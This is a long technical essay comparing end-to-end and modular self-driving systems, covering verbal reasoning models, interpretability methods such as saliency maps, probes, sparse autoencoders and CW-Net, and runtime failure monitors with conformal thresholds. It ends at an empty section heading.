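Critics of black-box driving often blame the system's design, particularly end-to-end training. Some would keep separate modules that exchange readable messages. Others would train the system end to end but have it write out its reasoning before it plans a path.

### The case for end-to-end training

Tesla and Wayve argue that hand-designed interfaces between modules discard information and that nobody can write a rule for every case. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), a thesis that sets out Wayve's approach, argues that modular systems with hand-written planning assume engineers can list every relevant feature and situation. It favours a single network that learns from expert driving, with cameras and GPS as its only sensors.

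*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) explains that useful information can be lost between modules. A network that receives the whole image can learn to draw indirect conclusions from details such as bystanders staring at something behind a parked van, which a planner would miss if it received only a list of object locations. The survey adds that modular systems solve some problems that are harder than driving requires. For example, passing a row of parked cars requires knowing that there is room, but not the exact length of each car.

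Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that a single network like Tesla's version 12 can learn from every takeover by a human driver, without anyone labelling the images. They also report that large driving models respond well to roadworks and emergency vehicles that nobody programmed them to handle. But most of these cars still have a human supervisor, so their record doesn't show how the software would cope alone.

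Companies also switch to end-to-end training to save on staff who label objects and programmers who write the code between modules, Koopman explains in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*. Koopman thinks end-to-end training gets the first 90 percent of driving working with much less effort, and calls it seductive but dangerous for safety. The savings have no bearing on how a car handles the remaining 10 percent.

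### The case for structure

Mobileye argues that a modular structure gives stronger supervision and allows independent checks. If a recorded driver steers round an obstacle, an end-to-end system trained only on the driver's path has to learn which of the millions of pixels explain it. A modular system's perception stage also learns from a label on the obstacle itself. But end-to-end systems can use such labels too, as TransFuser and UniAD do, so the supervision argument supports using labels more than it supports training the modules separately.

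Independent checks are valuable if they fail at different times. Two detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million if their failures were unrelated. The lidar and camera detectors that Cao and colleagues compared missed the same 31 percent of objects, whereas the overlap would have been 21 percent if they had failed independently. A second detector still helps a great deal, though less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

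Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that end-to-end systems malfunction more because they have more room to learn shortcuts, and that finding the source of a fault becomes nearly impossible. The first claim is only partly convincing, because a narrow interface removes only some shortcuts. PlanT 2.0, the planner that receives true object positions from the simulator, still learned to rely on traffic cones. The second claim is more convincing, since readable messages help engineers find faults.

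Bosch wants the advantages of both separate modules and end-to-end training. Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, described a system that keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together, so that the interfaces between them adapt. This makes it less certain that people can read the interfaces, since training can change what information they carry. According to Yoshida, Pillin gave no clear answer when an audience member asked how interpretable the interfaces were.

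### A fallen motorcyclist in both designs

Suppose a motorcyclist is lying across the lane 40 metres ahead. The car's object detector has categories for pedestrians, motorcycles and cars, but none for a person on the ground.

In a modular system, the first stage can fail to report the rider. The detector might give "pedestrian" a score of 0.35 and "motorcycle" 0.30, but report only objects that score above 0.5. The planner then receives data showing an empty lane.

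With a category for unknown objects, the perception stage would represent the rider as a box in the lane, perhaps 1.8 metres long and 40 centimetres high. The few numbers that describe the box don't distinguish a person from a roll of carpet. The prediction stage may forecast that the object will stay still, although the rider could try to get up. The planner may then apply a rule for debris and pass 30 centimetres away.

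Engineers can replay the recording and read the messages to find which of these faults occurred, then repair it separately. If the box is missing, they can label pictures of people lying down and retrain the detector. If the box is there but the car passes too close, they can add posture to the message or change the rule about unknown objects. They still have to test the whole car afterwards, because changing one part can alter the behaviour of another, which is how Waymo's trouble with school buses began.

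An end-to-end system doesn't have to assign the rider to a fixed category, so it could respond to a helmet on the road or to other drivers slowing down. But if nothing in training rewarded telling a fallen rider from a patch of tar, the image features may hardly differ between the two. Even if they do differ, the difference may be lost when the network compresses the scene into a few hundred numbers, or the last stage may never have learned to stop in response to it. An engineer who sees only the planned path can't tell which of these faults occurred, because the path runs through the rider in every case.

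The usual fix is to add recordings or simulations of fallen riders and retrain. Retraining can correct all the stages at once, without anyone finding out which was at fault, but it can also change how the car drives in other situations. In either design, a rule that brakes for any persistent cluster of lidar points could stop the car in time.

### How Waymo combines the two

Waymo combines end-to-end training with structured outputs in the same model. According to Waymo, the model's components pass embeddings to each other, which are lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. Waymo uses the structured outputs to validate the system's decisions while the car is driving, to run simulations and to score driving during training.

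A 2026 presentation by Waymo describes a driving system with three main parts. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, interprets the scene. A decoder uses both results to produce driving actions and predictions about other road users. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning to drive on their own, so the encoder handles fast reactions and the language model handles unusual situations.

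In the case of the fallen motorcyclist, the embeddings could carry details of the rider's posture that the object list lacks, and a check against the list could reject a path through the rider. The check adds less if the plan and the list both come from the same encoder, because it can't catch a rider the encoder misses.

Waymo defends this design on safety grounds. Thirumalai told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Yet Understanding AI reports that a model trained end to end controls Waymo's commercial fleet, so the company's low crash rate is not evidence for separately trained modules. It isn't evidence for end-to-end training alone either, because the checks, maps and remote assistants also contribute to it. Koopman argues that a car with a new end-to-end system is effectively a different vehicle, and doubts that safety data from the old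 system applies to it.

### Reasoning in words before planning a path

Vision-language-action models offer another way to cope with new scenes. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that generates a short explanation and then plans a path. It first turns each camera image into 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes. It uses these tokens and the car's recent motion to generate text such as "nudge right to avoid construction barriers", one token at a time. A second network then plans about six seconds of driving. It starts from random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in ten steps, using the images, the car's motion and the text at each step.

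If $x$ is the scene, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the path, the model factors the problem as

$$p(r,a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid r,x).$$

The last term contains both $r$ and $x$, so the path can depend on the text, but training may also produce a model that plans mostly from the images.

NVIDIA added reasoning labels to 700,000 clips from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. Each label names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, both from a fixed list, and their causes. The causes must be visible before the decision, because earlier datasets sometimes explained a manoeuvre by something that happened later. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes a similar collection from Motional, another self-driving company, which contains 20,000 clips of rare events, or 105 hours selected from 10,000.

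Verbal reasoning might help because it can turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar instruction. The driving data may contain no fallen motorcyclists, but the text and images used in pretraining probably link a person lying in the road with injury. If the model writes "stop for the person in the lane", the path network receives a sentence much like those in its training data for ordinary pedestrians. This addresses the worst failures in Fail2Drive, where the car had to do something new. It won't help if the model fails to detect the rider, or if the path doesn't follow the text.

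NVIDIA compared models trained on the same clips with and without reasoning. Each model proposed six paths, and the researchers measured error as the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. Reasoning helped more in challenging scenes, where it reduced the error from 99 to 87 centimetres, than in ordinary scenes, where the error fell from 83 to 79 centimetres.

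The closed-loop results are less certain. Across 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11 percent, down from 17 percent. NVIDIA also reports a 25 percent reduction in close encounters with other road users, but the rate fell only from 4 percent (±3 points) to 3 percent (±2 points). The distance driven between at-fault incidents hardly changed. The comparison also does not show whether the model benefited from writing the text while driving or from the extra labels in training.

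The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car going 54 kilometres per hour travels 1.5 metres. Waymo's objection about speed therefore doesn't rule out language-based designs, at least when the reasoning is short and a separate network produces the path.

### How reasoning models handled rare scenes in Germany

*LongTail Driving Scenarios with Reasoning Traces* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on rare scenes from real roads. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios from Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, split into 500 for training, 100 for validation and 400 for testing. The scenarios include roadworks, heavy rain, snow, accidents and road closures. In one, the car drives in the oncoming lane to get round a sit-in by climate activists.

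Each scenario has four seconds of video from six cameras and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". Researchers who work on self-driving also explained, in English, Spanish or Chinese, why the driver steered and changed speed. The models had to plan the next five seconds.

Several paths may be acceptable, so Wagner and colleagues compared each plan with three reference paths and scored it from 0 to 10. A plan like the expert's scores up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction up to 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. A partial match receives part of the score, so a plan with a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed path scores 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the references scores 3.5. Jerky or winding driving lowers the score by up to two points.

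The general-purpose models had no training on these scenes. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini Robotics and GPT-5 received a single front-camera image, the car's recent path and the instruction. UniAD and DMAD, a newer end-to-end model, had both been trained on nuScenes. The table also shows Gemma 3, a smaller open model, under four conditions.

| Model | Average | Specially selected scenes | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
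| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.99 | 4.74 | 7.11 | 4.37 |
| GPT-5 | 4.48 | 4.44 | 5.89 | 3.70 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 | 4.35 | 4.15 | 6.24 | 3.72 |
| DMAD | 3.85 | 3.79 | 3.82 | 3.39 |
| UniAD | 3.60 | 3.51 | 3.32 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 3, no examples | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3, three examples | 3.95 | 4.01 | 3.71 | 4.37 |
| Gemma 3, three examples with reasoning | 3.80 | 3.93 | 3.68 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 3, path calculated from its stated actions | 4.61 | 5.24 | 3.95 | 4.37 |

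The large language models generalised better than the two end-to-end planners, but still poorly. Even Gemini 3 Pro scored only half the maximum, and UniAD's average was barely above the 3.5 given to a plan that matches nothing. Gemini's highest score was for night scenes, which count as rare here because they make up only 12 percent of nuScenes. It scored much lower on snow and on the specially selected scenes.

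These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Gemini and GPT-5 are far larger than UniAD and learned from far more data. They might have outperformed it even without reasoning. A later revision of the study added models built for driving, and one that reasons, AutoVLA, scored below both UniAD and DMAD. Asking the open models to reason slightly lowered their scores. Wagner and colleagues suspect this is because these models learned to reason mainly about mathematics and code.

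Wagner and colleagues then checked whether each planned path matched the actions in the reasoning. One program sorted the path into categories such as "steer slightly left", and another sorted the text into the same categories. Over the five seconds, the path and text matched 51 percent of the time for Qwen3-VL, 30 percent for Gemma 3 and 27 percent for Pixtral. Agreement on steering was between 12 and 22 percent, about what random guessing among five categories would give. In the revision, agreement ranged from 3 to 50 percent across models, and hiding the reasoning from a model barely changed its path.

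Gemma's stated actions were closer to the expert's driving than its planned path was. The researchers therefore discarded the path and calculated a new one from the stated actions, using a simple formula for a car's motion. Gemma's average score rose from 3.80 to 4.61. This suggests that some language models can choose roughly the right action but are bad at turning it into coordinates. The method was crude, though. For Qwen3-VL and Pixtral, the calculated paths scored higher than those the models had produced when given three plain examples, but ended up much further from the expert's.

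### Does the path depend on the stated reasoning?

A model's written reasoning can match its path without causing it, since both could follow from the image. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested for causation by editing the reasoning of four driving models without changing the images. An edit might change "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the effect of the edit, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

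In Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, reversing the decision moved the path by 64 centimetres on average, or 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Removing the text altogether affected AutoVLA and another model, ORION, more than most changes to its meaning did. Changing ORION's text to recommend the opposite action changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did.

AutoVLA nevertheless seemed to follow its reasoning closely. When its text committed to left or right, the path went that way in 187 of 202 scenes. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may explain both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss. That figure may be too low, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could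 count as a contradiction.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) also found, in the CARLA simulator, that a model's driving can agree with its text without depending much on what the text means. ORION's driving agreed with its text more often than Alpamayo's did. But shuffling the words of an explanation that made ORION slow down had the same effect as the original, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed it almost twice as much.

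Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the model travelled 20 metres less in six seconds than it would have without the text. On another route, it kept getting stuck because its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With an inserted instruction to accelerate, it finished the route in all four attempts.

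These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road, because CARLA's images look unlike the real video that Alpamayo learned from. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the text had less influence when an obstacle was easy to see. This is often desirable, since a car should ignore the sentence "the road is clear" when a pedestrian is standing in front of it. But the text may therefore matter most in unfamiliar scenes, where the model is more likely to get it wrong.

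Training a model to give better explanations can make them match its driving less closely, unless developers also reward consistency between the two. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, the grade for its reasoning rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of paths that matched the text fell from 62 to 53 percent. Adding a reward for consistency raised that share to 85 percent and made the paths more accurate.

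### Comparing designs on the same data

Few studies have trained separate modules and an end-to-end system on the same data and then tested both in unfamiliar scenes. *Learning a Decision Module by Imitating Driver's Control Behaviors* (2019) compared the two in an empty simulated town. The modular system took 15 hours to train, compared with 31 for the end-to-end system, and drove more smoothly. The end-to-end system crossed the lane line on a sharp turn. Because the town was empty, the test provides little evidence of how either system would respond to hazards such as a fallen motorcyclist. Both kinds of system have also changed a lot since then.

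Inconsistent labels make the designs harder to compare. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places TransFuser and UniAD close to a hybrid category, although researchers usually call both end-to-end. Differences in training can also matter as much as differences in design. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the error of simulation-trained ORION models on real recordings. An extra training step that compares each scene with a stored set of driving patterns cut the error from 0.98 to 0.68 without training on any real examples.

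A fair comparison would need four systems, one for each combination of modules trained separately or together, with or without written reasoning. All four would need the same recordings, labels, pretrained image network and computing budget. Researchers would choose the unfamiliar scenes in advance, remove anything similar from the training data, and test the systems closed-loop. They would score braking, steering round obstacles and new manoeuvres separately, as Fail2Drive did.

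They would also need many more scenes than existing studies use. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between close-encounter rates of 3 and 4 percent would require about 5,300 independent scenes per system, compared with NVIDIA's 75. Running every system through the same scenes would reduce the number needed.

The comparison should also test repairs, since ease of repair is one of the main arguments for modules. Researchers could give each team the same failures and the same number of working hours, then test the repaired cars on new variations of those scenes and on ordinary driving. If the modular car handled more fallen riders but began stopping for shadows, its readable messages would have helped the engineers find the fault but not repair it well.

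## Can a network's internal signals show that it is about to fail?

When an end-to-end system makes a mistake, engineers have no readable messages to check, but they can record everything the network calculates. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which change with the scene, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Engineers can study the activations offline to look for faults, and a monitor in the car can watch them for signs of trouble while it drives. If either method worked well, it would undermine the premise that nobody can inspect the learned rule.

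### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the pixels of an image by their influence on the network's output. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel $x_i$, how much the output $f$ would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

If $f$ is the planned speed and the map is brightest over a red light, an engineer may conclude that the car is stopping for the light. Researchers working on self-driving cars have relied heavily on such maps. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists eight studies that use them and only one that explains a trained network's intermediate representations.

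In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that explains the network's decisions should change greatly in both tests. Simple gradient maps did change, but maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed. These maps mostly traced edges in the image, which makes them look convincing because the edges outline objects.

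Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, describe further problems with heat maps of two driving models, GTRS and iPAD. Part of a network may respond to rain or darkness, which have no specific location in the image. Another part may respond to everything except a certain object. In GTRS, the way the convolutional layers step across the image tends to produce bright patches in the centre, which can hide the real signal. Because the road ahead is usually in the centre too, an engineer could easily mistake such a patch for attention to the road.

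### Probes

A probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose an engineer collects the activations $h$ from 10,000 scenes, half of them with a red light, and trains a small classifier on them:

$$p(\text{red light}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. The driving network itself doesn't change. If the probe works on new scenes, information about red lights is present in the activations.

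The planner may still not use that information, as when TransFuser drew an accurate road map but steered into the opposing lane. A probe can also succeed by recognising the street instead of the light. Motzkus and Bernhard guarded against this by testing their probes on drives the probes had not been trained on. They also trained a probe to identify which recording a scene came from, and marked down any set of features that made this easy.

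### Splitting activations into features

A probe can only find concepts that an engineer thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without using labels. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several, and sparse autoencoders try to separate them.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and represents "red light" as (1, 0), "car ahead" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "left turn" as (−0.5, −0.87). All three concepts change the first number, so an engineer who looks at it alone learns little. But if only one concept is present at a time, the two numbers together identify it.

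A sparse autoencoder uses this idea on a larger scale. It turns the activations $h$ into a list of features $z$, keeps only the $k$ largest, and tries to rebuild the original activations from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recurring pattern. Engineers then name each feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most strongly.

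*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a planner that receives one front-camera image, the car's past motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, corresponding to left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The groups alone predicted the instruction with 98.3 percent accuracy.

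That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction was one of the planner's inputs. When Gagvani and colleagues varied the inputs separately, the image alone accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the features, and its interaction with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 percent. The remaining two thirds came from the instruction and the past motion. These shares depend on the few instructions and motions they tried, but they fit the evidence that planners rely heavily on the car's own motion.

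Motzkus and Bernhard took their features from the stage just before each model scores its candidate paths. One feature in GTRS responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In a scene where the car could have turned left but went straight, this feature was highly active and counted against the chosen path. A list of active features therefore shows what the network detected, but engineers need a further step to find out how each feature affected the choice of path.

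Motzkus and Bernhard got the best driving score, 0.552, from an autoencoder with 1,024 features, compared with 0.497 for one with 256. But the larger autoencoder spread information about speed and steering across more features, which made each feature harder to name.

### Changing a feature to see what the car does

To find out whether a feature affects the driving, engineers can change it and run the rest of the network again. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced one feature at a time with its average value, $\bar z_i$, and measured the change in each of the model's scores:

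$$\Delta_i = \left|f(z) - f\big(z \text{ with } z_i = \bar z_i\big)\right|.$$

GTRS gives each candidate path separate scores for collisions, progress, traffic lights and so on. Motzkus and Bernhard found that features for a car ahead affected all of these scores. The features' influence on the collision scores was much stronger for paths likely to hit that car, as it should be. But one "car ahead" feature also influenced the traffic-light score. They think the model learned this because a car close in front often means an intersection or a light is nearby. If so, the model is using the car as a shortcut when it scores paths for traffic lights.

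An engineer who finds a feature linked to errors can set it to zero without retraining the network. Motzkus and Bernhard report that suppressing such features improved collision avoidance, traffic-light compliance and staying on the road. But the network may use the same feature for several purposes. Removing "car ahead" everywhere might fix the traffic-light score but cause a collision, so it would be safer to cut only the feature's connection to that score.

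Gagvani and colleagues compared two kinds of intervention. They first edited the image, for example by changing a green light to red, and recorded which features responded. In one such scene, the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. They then turned up the responsive features one by one without editing the image. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 percent of cases, while chance would give 50 percent. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3 percent of the variation in the other. Many features that react to a red light evidently do little to stop the car.

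Using the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 candidate paths reduced the average error by 3.4 percent. The same correction with ordinary activations achieved 80 percent of that gain. All these tests compared planned paths with recordings, so nobody knows yet how the interventions would work in a moving car.

### CW-Net

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, September 2026), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and Motional put explanations on the dashboard of a real car. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), rebuilds the last stage of a planner so that its choice has to pass through named concepts.

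The planner was a separate module, trained on 80 hours of human driving, that received a list of objects from the perception system. For each of 146 candidate paths in a scene, it calculated a list of numbers, $z_i$, describing the scene together with path $\tau_i$. A final layer turned those numbers into a score for how humanlike the path was, and the car followed the path with the highest score.

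Kenny and colleagues removed that final layer and put two small networks in its place. The first, $C$, estimates the probability of eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to cyclist" and "slow". The second, $R'$, scores the path from those estimates alone:

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_{\tau_i} R'\big(C(z_i)\big).$$

They trained $C$ on labelled scenes and $R'$ to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left everything else unchanged. In simulation, the new planner's driving results were within 1 percent of the old one's. A screen in the car showed the concept probabilities for the chosen path.

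#### Three surprises on a test track

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up zone. The safety driver assumed the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars by hand and switched the self-driving system back on, the car set off.

Elsewhere, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. Shortly before each stop, the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" rose, although there was no vehicle there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

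In the third case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent. The driver noticed this and began switching on the self-driving system at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive data about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

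*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, describes this planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps".

#### Did people predict the car better?

Three incidents on a track are too few to show how much explanations help drivers in general, so Kenny and colleagues also ran online studies. Nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched the track incidents, first without the explanations and then with them. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved their understanding with the explanations, and people who understood more also tended to predict the car's behaviour better. These counts include people who only became more confident in a correct answer, and some of the improvement may have come from watching the video a second time.

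In a larger study, about 100 people watched recordings made while a safety driver drove by hand in Las Vegas and CW-Net ran in the background. One group saw CW-Net's concepts, and a control group saw information about the car's motion. When the system's behaviour was surprising, the group that saw the concepts predicted it better, by 0.61 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 1.01). If scores follow a bell curve, an average member of that group would beat about 73 percent of the control group. The concepts made no significant difference when the behaviour was unsurprising.

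In an earlier version of the study under the same title, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) used a weaker test. They asked 120 people how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief. Those who had seen the explanations agreed less, but they had just read a different explanation, so this shows little about whether they could predict what the car would do.

The evidence therefore supports a modest benefit for people watching recordings of surprising moments that researchers chose. It doesn't show that drivers would take over sooner or crash less. According to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A car moving at 54 kilometres per hour travels 15 metres for each second the driver spends reading a screen.

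#### How faithful are the explanations?

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the final score depends only on the concepts. This is an advantage over explanations that a separate network generates afterwards. This advantage doesn't apply to the pick-up zone, where they used a variant whose concept classifier ran alongside the planner and did not affect its choice. The driver's experiment with the parked cars is better evidence in that case.

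In the published results, a concept that CW-Net's classifier marked as present was actually present only 23 percent of the time on average, although MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes CW-Net as identifying concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. "Slow" was fairly reliable and "close to cyclist" almost useless. Yet $R'$ could use these poor labels to choose among 146 paths nearly as well as the original planner. The probabilities must therefore contain information that the concept names don't describe, such as small differences between paths. Another MIT News article calls this problem information leakage. If "approaching stopped vehicle" partly encodes the distance to a kerb, for example, the number on the screen does influence the braking, but the driver will misunderstand why.

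Kenny and colleagues argue that an inaccurate concept can be useful because it may reveal a gap in what the planner has learned. The cyclist example supports this. But a low probability could also mean that only the classifier is at fault, and the driver can't tell from the screen which explanation is right.

### Detecting trouble while the car drives

CW-Net relied on a person to notice that something was wrong. A driverless car needs a monitor that raises an alarm by itself. The network's own confidence, the obvious signal to use, is often high even for unfamiliar objects.

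Another approach is to train several networks on the same recordings with different random seeds and compare their plans. If the plans differ widely, the recordings may not have determined what the car should do. Judging by how often D'Amour and colleagues' image-recognition networks disagreed, an alarm that goes off when two networks disagree would miss about half of the photographs of objects in unusual settings and go off for a quarter of the ordinary ones. It would also stay silent whenever all the networks had learned the same shortcut. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

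A monitor can instead measure how far the current activations are from those seen in training. Engineers record the activations for the training scenes and fit a probability distribution $p$ to them. In the car, the monitor calculates

$$\text{novelty} = -\log p(h),$$

which is high when the activations $h$ are unlike the ones it has on record. The drawback is that one odd object in an ordinary street may hardly change the total.

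*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists other monitors, including some that reconstruct the camera image and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor, and some that check whether the vehicle follows written driving rules. It also proposes a monitor for vehicles that reason in words, which checks whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre.

#### Do internal signals add anything?

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) asked whether a monitor needs to look inside the network. They studied LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from seven cameras, and VAD, an end-to-end planner. They counted LaneSegNet as failing on a frame if the lanes it matched to real ones were off by more than 50 centimetres on average, and VAD as failing if its path was on average more than two metres from the human driver's.

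They compared novelty scores with probes trained to recognise failure and with monitors that received only what an outsider could see. Those monitors received the finished lane map for LaneSegNet, and the car's motion, the driving instruction and the planned path for VAD. The table shows the chance that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5.

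| System | What the monitor uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | Novelty of image activations, averaged over each image | 0.636 |
| LaneSegNet | Novelty of image activations, lower part of each image | 0.679 |
| LaneSegNet | Novelty of the overhead feature map | 0.729 |
| LaneSegNet | Probe trained on image and overhead activations | 0.780 |
| LaneSegNet | Finished lane map only | 0.825 |
| LaneSegNet | Finished lane map and activations | 0.811 |
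| VAD | Probe trained on planning activations | 0.868 |
| VAD | Car's motion, instruction and planned path | 0.924 |

Internal signals predicted failure, and novelty worked better when the monitor focused on the road area of the image. But the outside view predicted failure better in both systems, and adding the activations to it brought no clear gain. For LaneSegNet, after the riskiest 40 percent of frames were rejected, 22.9 percent of the remaining frames were failures with the best combination of the two, compared with 23.5 percent with the lane map alone.

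The planner's result is partly circular, since the monitor's inputs include the same path that determines whether the planner has failed. A fast car also covers more ground, so its path can easily end up two metres from the human's, and the monitor may be detecting little more than speed. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that couldn't be determined from the outside monitor's inputs, such as touching the edge of the road or coming too close to other road users. They still found no measurable benefit from adding the activations.

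This is evidence against the idea that a network's internal state gives an early warning unavailable elsewhere. It is less conclusive for unfamiliar scenes, because the test frames came from the same datasets as the training frames. Most of the failures were probably ordinary errors, such as a badly placed lane line at a complicated junction. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work by Wiederer and others in which novelty scores were good at detecting new kinds of scene, while trained probes were better at predicting errors. A monitor trained on known failures could do very well in a test like this and still fail to give a warning in an unfamiliar scene, such as a flooded road.

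### What conformal prediction guarantees

Every detector needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold with a guaranteed error rate, regardless of the network's internal structure.

Suppose engineers calculate the novelty score for 999 ordinary scenes that played no part in training. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the 990th. If the next scene is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000. The chance that it is among the top ten, and so above the threshold, is at most 1 percent. In general, with $n$ scenes and a permitted false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

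$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The same reasoning can set a safety margin around a predicted position. If a pedestrian's real position was within 80 centimetres of the forecast in 95 percent of past cases, a planner can keep the car out of a circle of about that radius around the new forecast.

The guarantee requires the new scene to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the scenes were equally likely to arrive in any order. Consecutive frames from one drive don't satisfy this, because each is nearly a copy of the one before. Neither do scenes from a snowy city when the old ones came from Phoenix. The margin around the pedestrian is therefore least trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions, even though the planner needs it most there.

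The guarantee is also an average. If 90 percent of scenes are in daylight, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the rate at night could be 5.5 percent and the overall rate would still be 1 percent. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it while missing 99 percent of unfamiliar scenes.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and raises false alarms on only 1 percent of ordinary ones. If 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million scenes include 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 ordinary scenes. The share of alarms that are real is

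$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} = 0.94\%,$$

or fewer than 1 in 100. If a scene lasts ten seconds, the car meets an unfamiliar one about every 28 hours and raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

Catching the last 5 percent of unfamiliar scenes would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms come from ordinary ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Engineers would need more than 10,000 independent ordinary scenes just to set a conformal threshold that strict.

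If a second detector's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to about 100 per million scenes and still catch 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. But low sun or spray may well cause errors in both. If the second detector repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms, about 2,000 remain, and only 4 percent of alarms come from unfamiliar scenes.

Context can help more. Near roadworks, perhaps 1 scene in 100 is unfamiliar. Almost half of the same single detector's alarms there would be correct, so a car could reasonably give an alarm more weight where its map shows construction.

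An unfamiliar scene is also not necessarily dangerous. A car may drive past a parade float without trouble and then fail to stop for an ordinary school bus.

### What the car should do on an alarm

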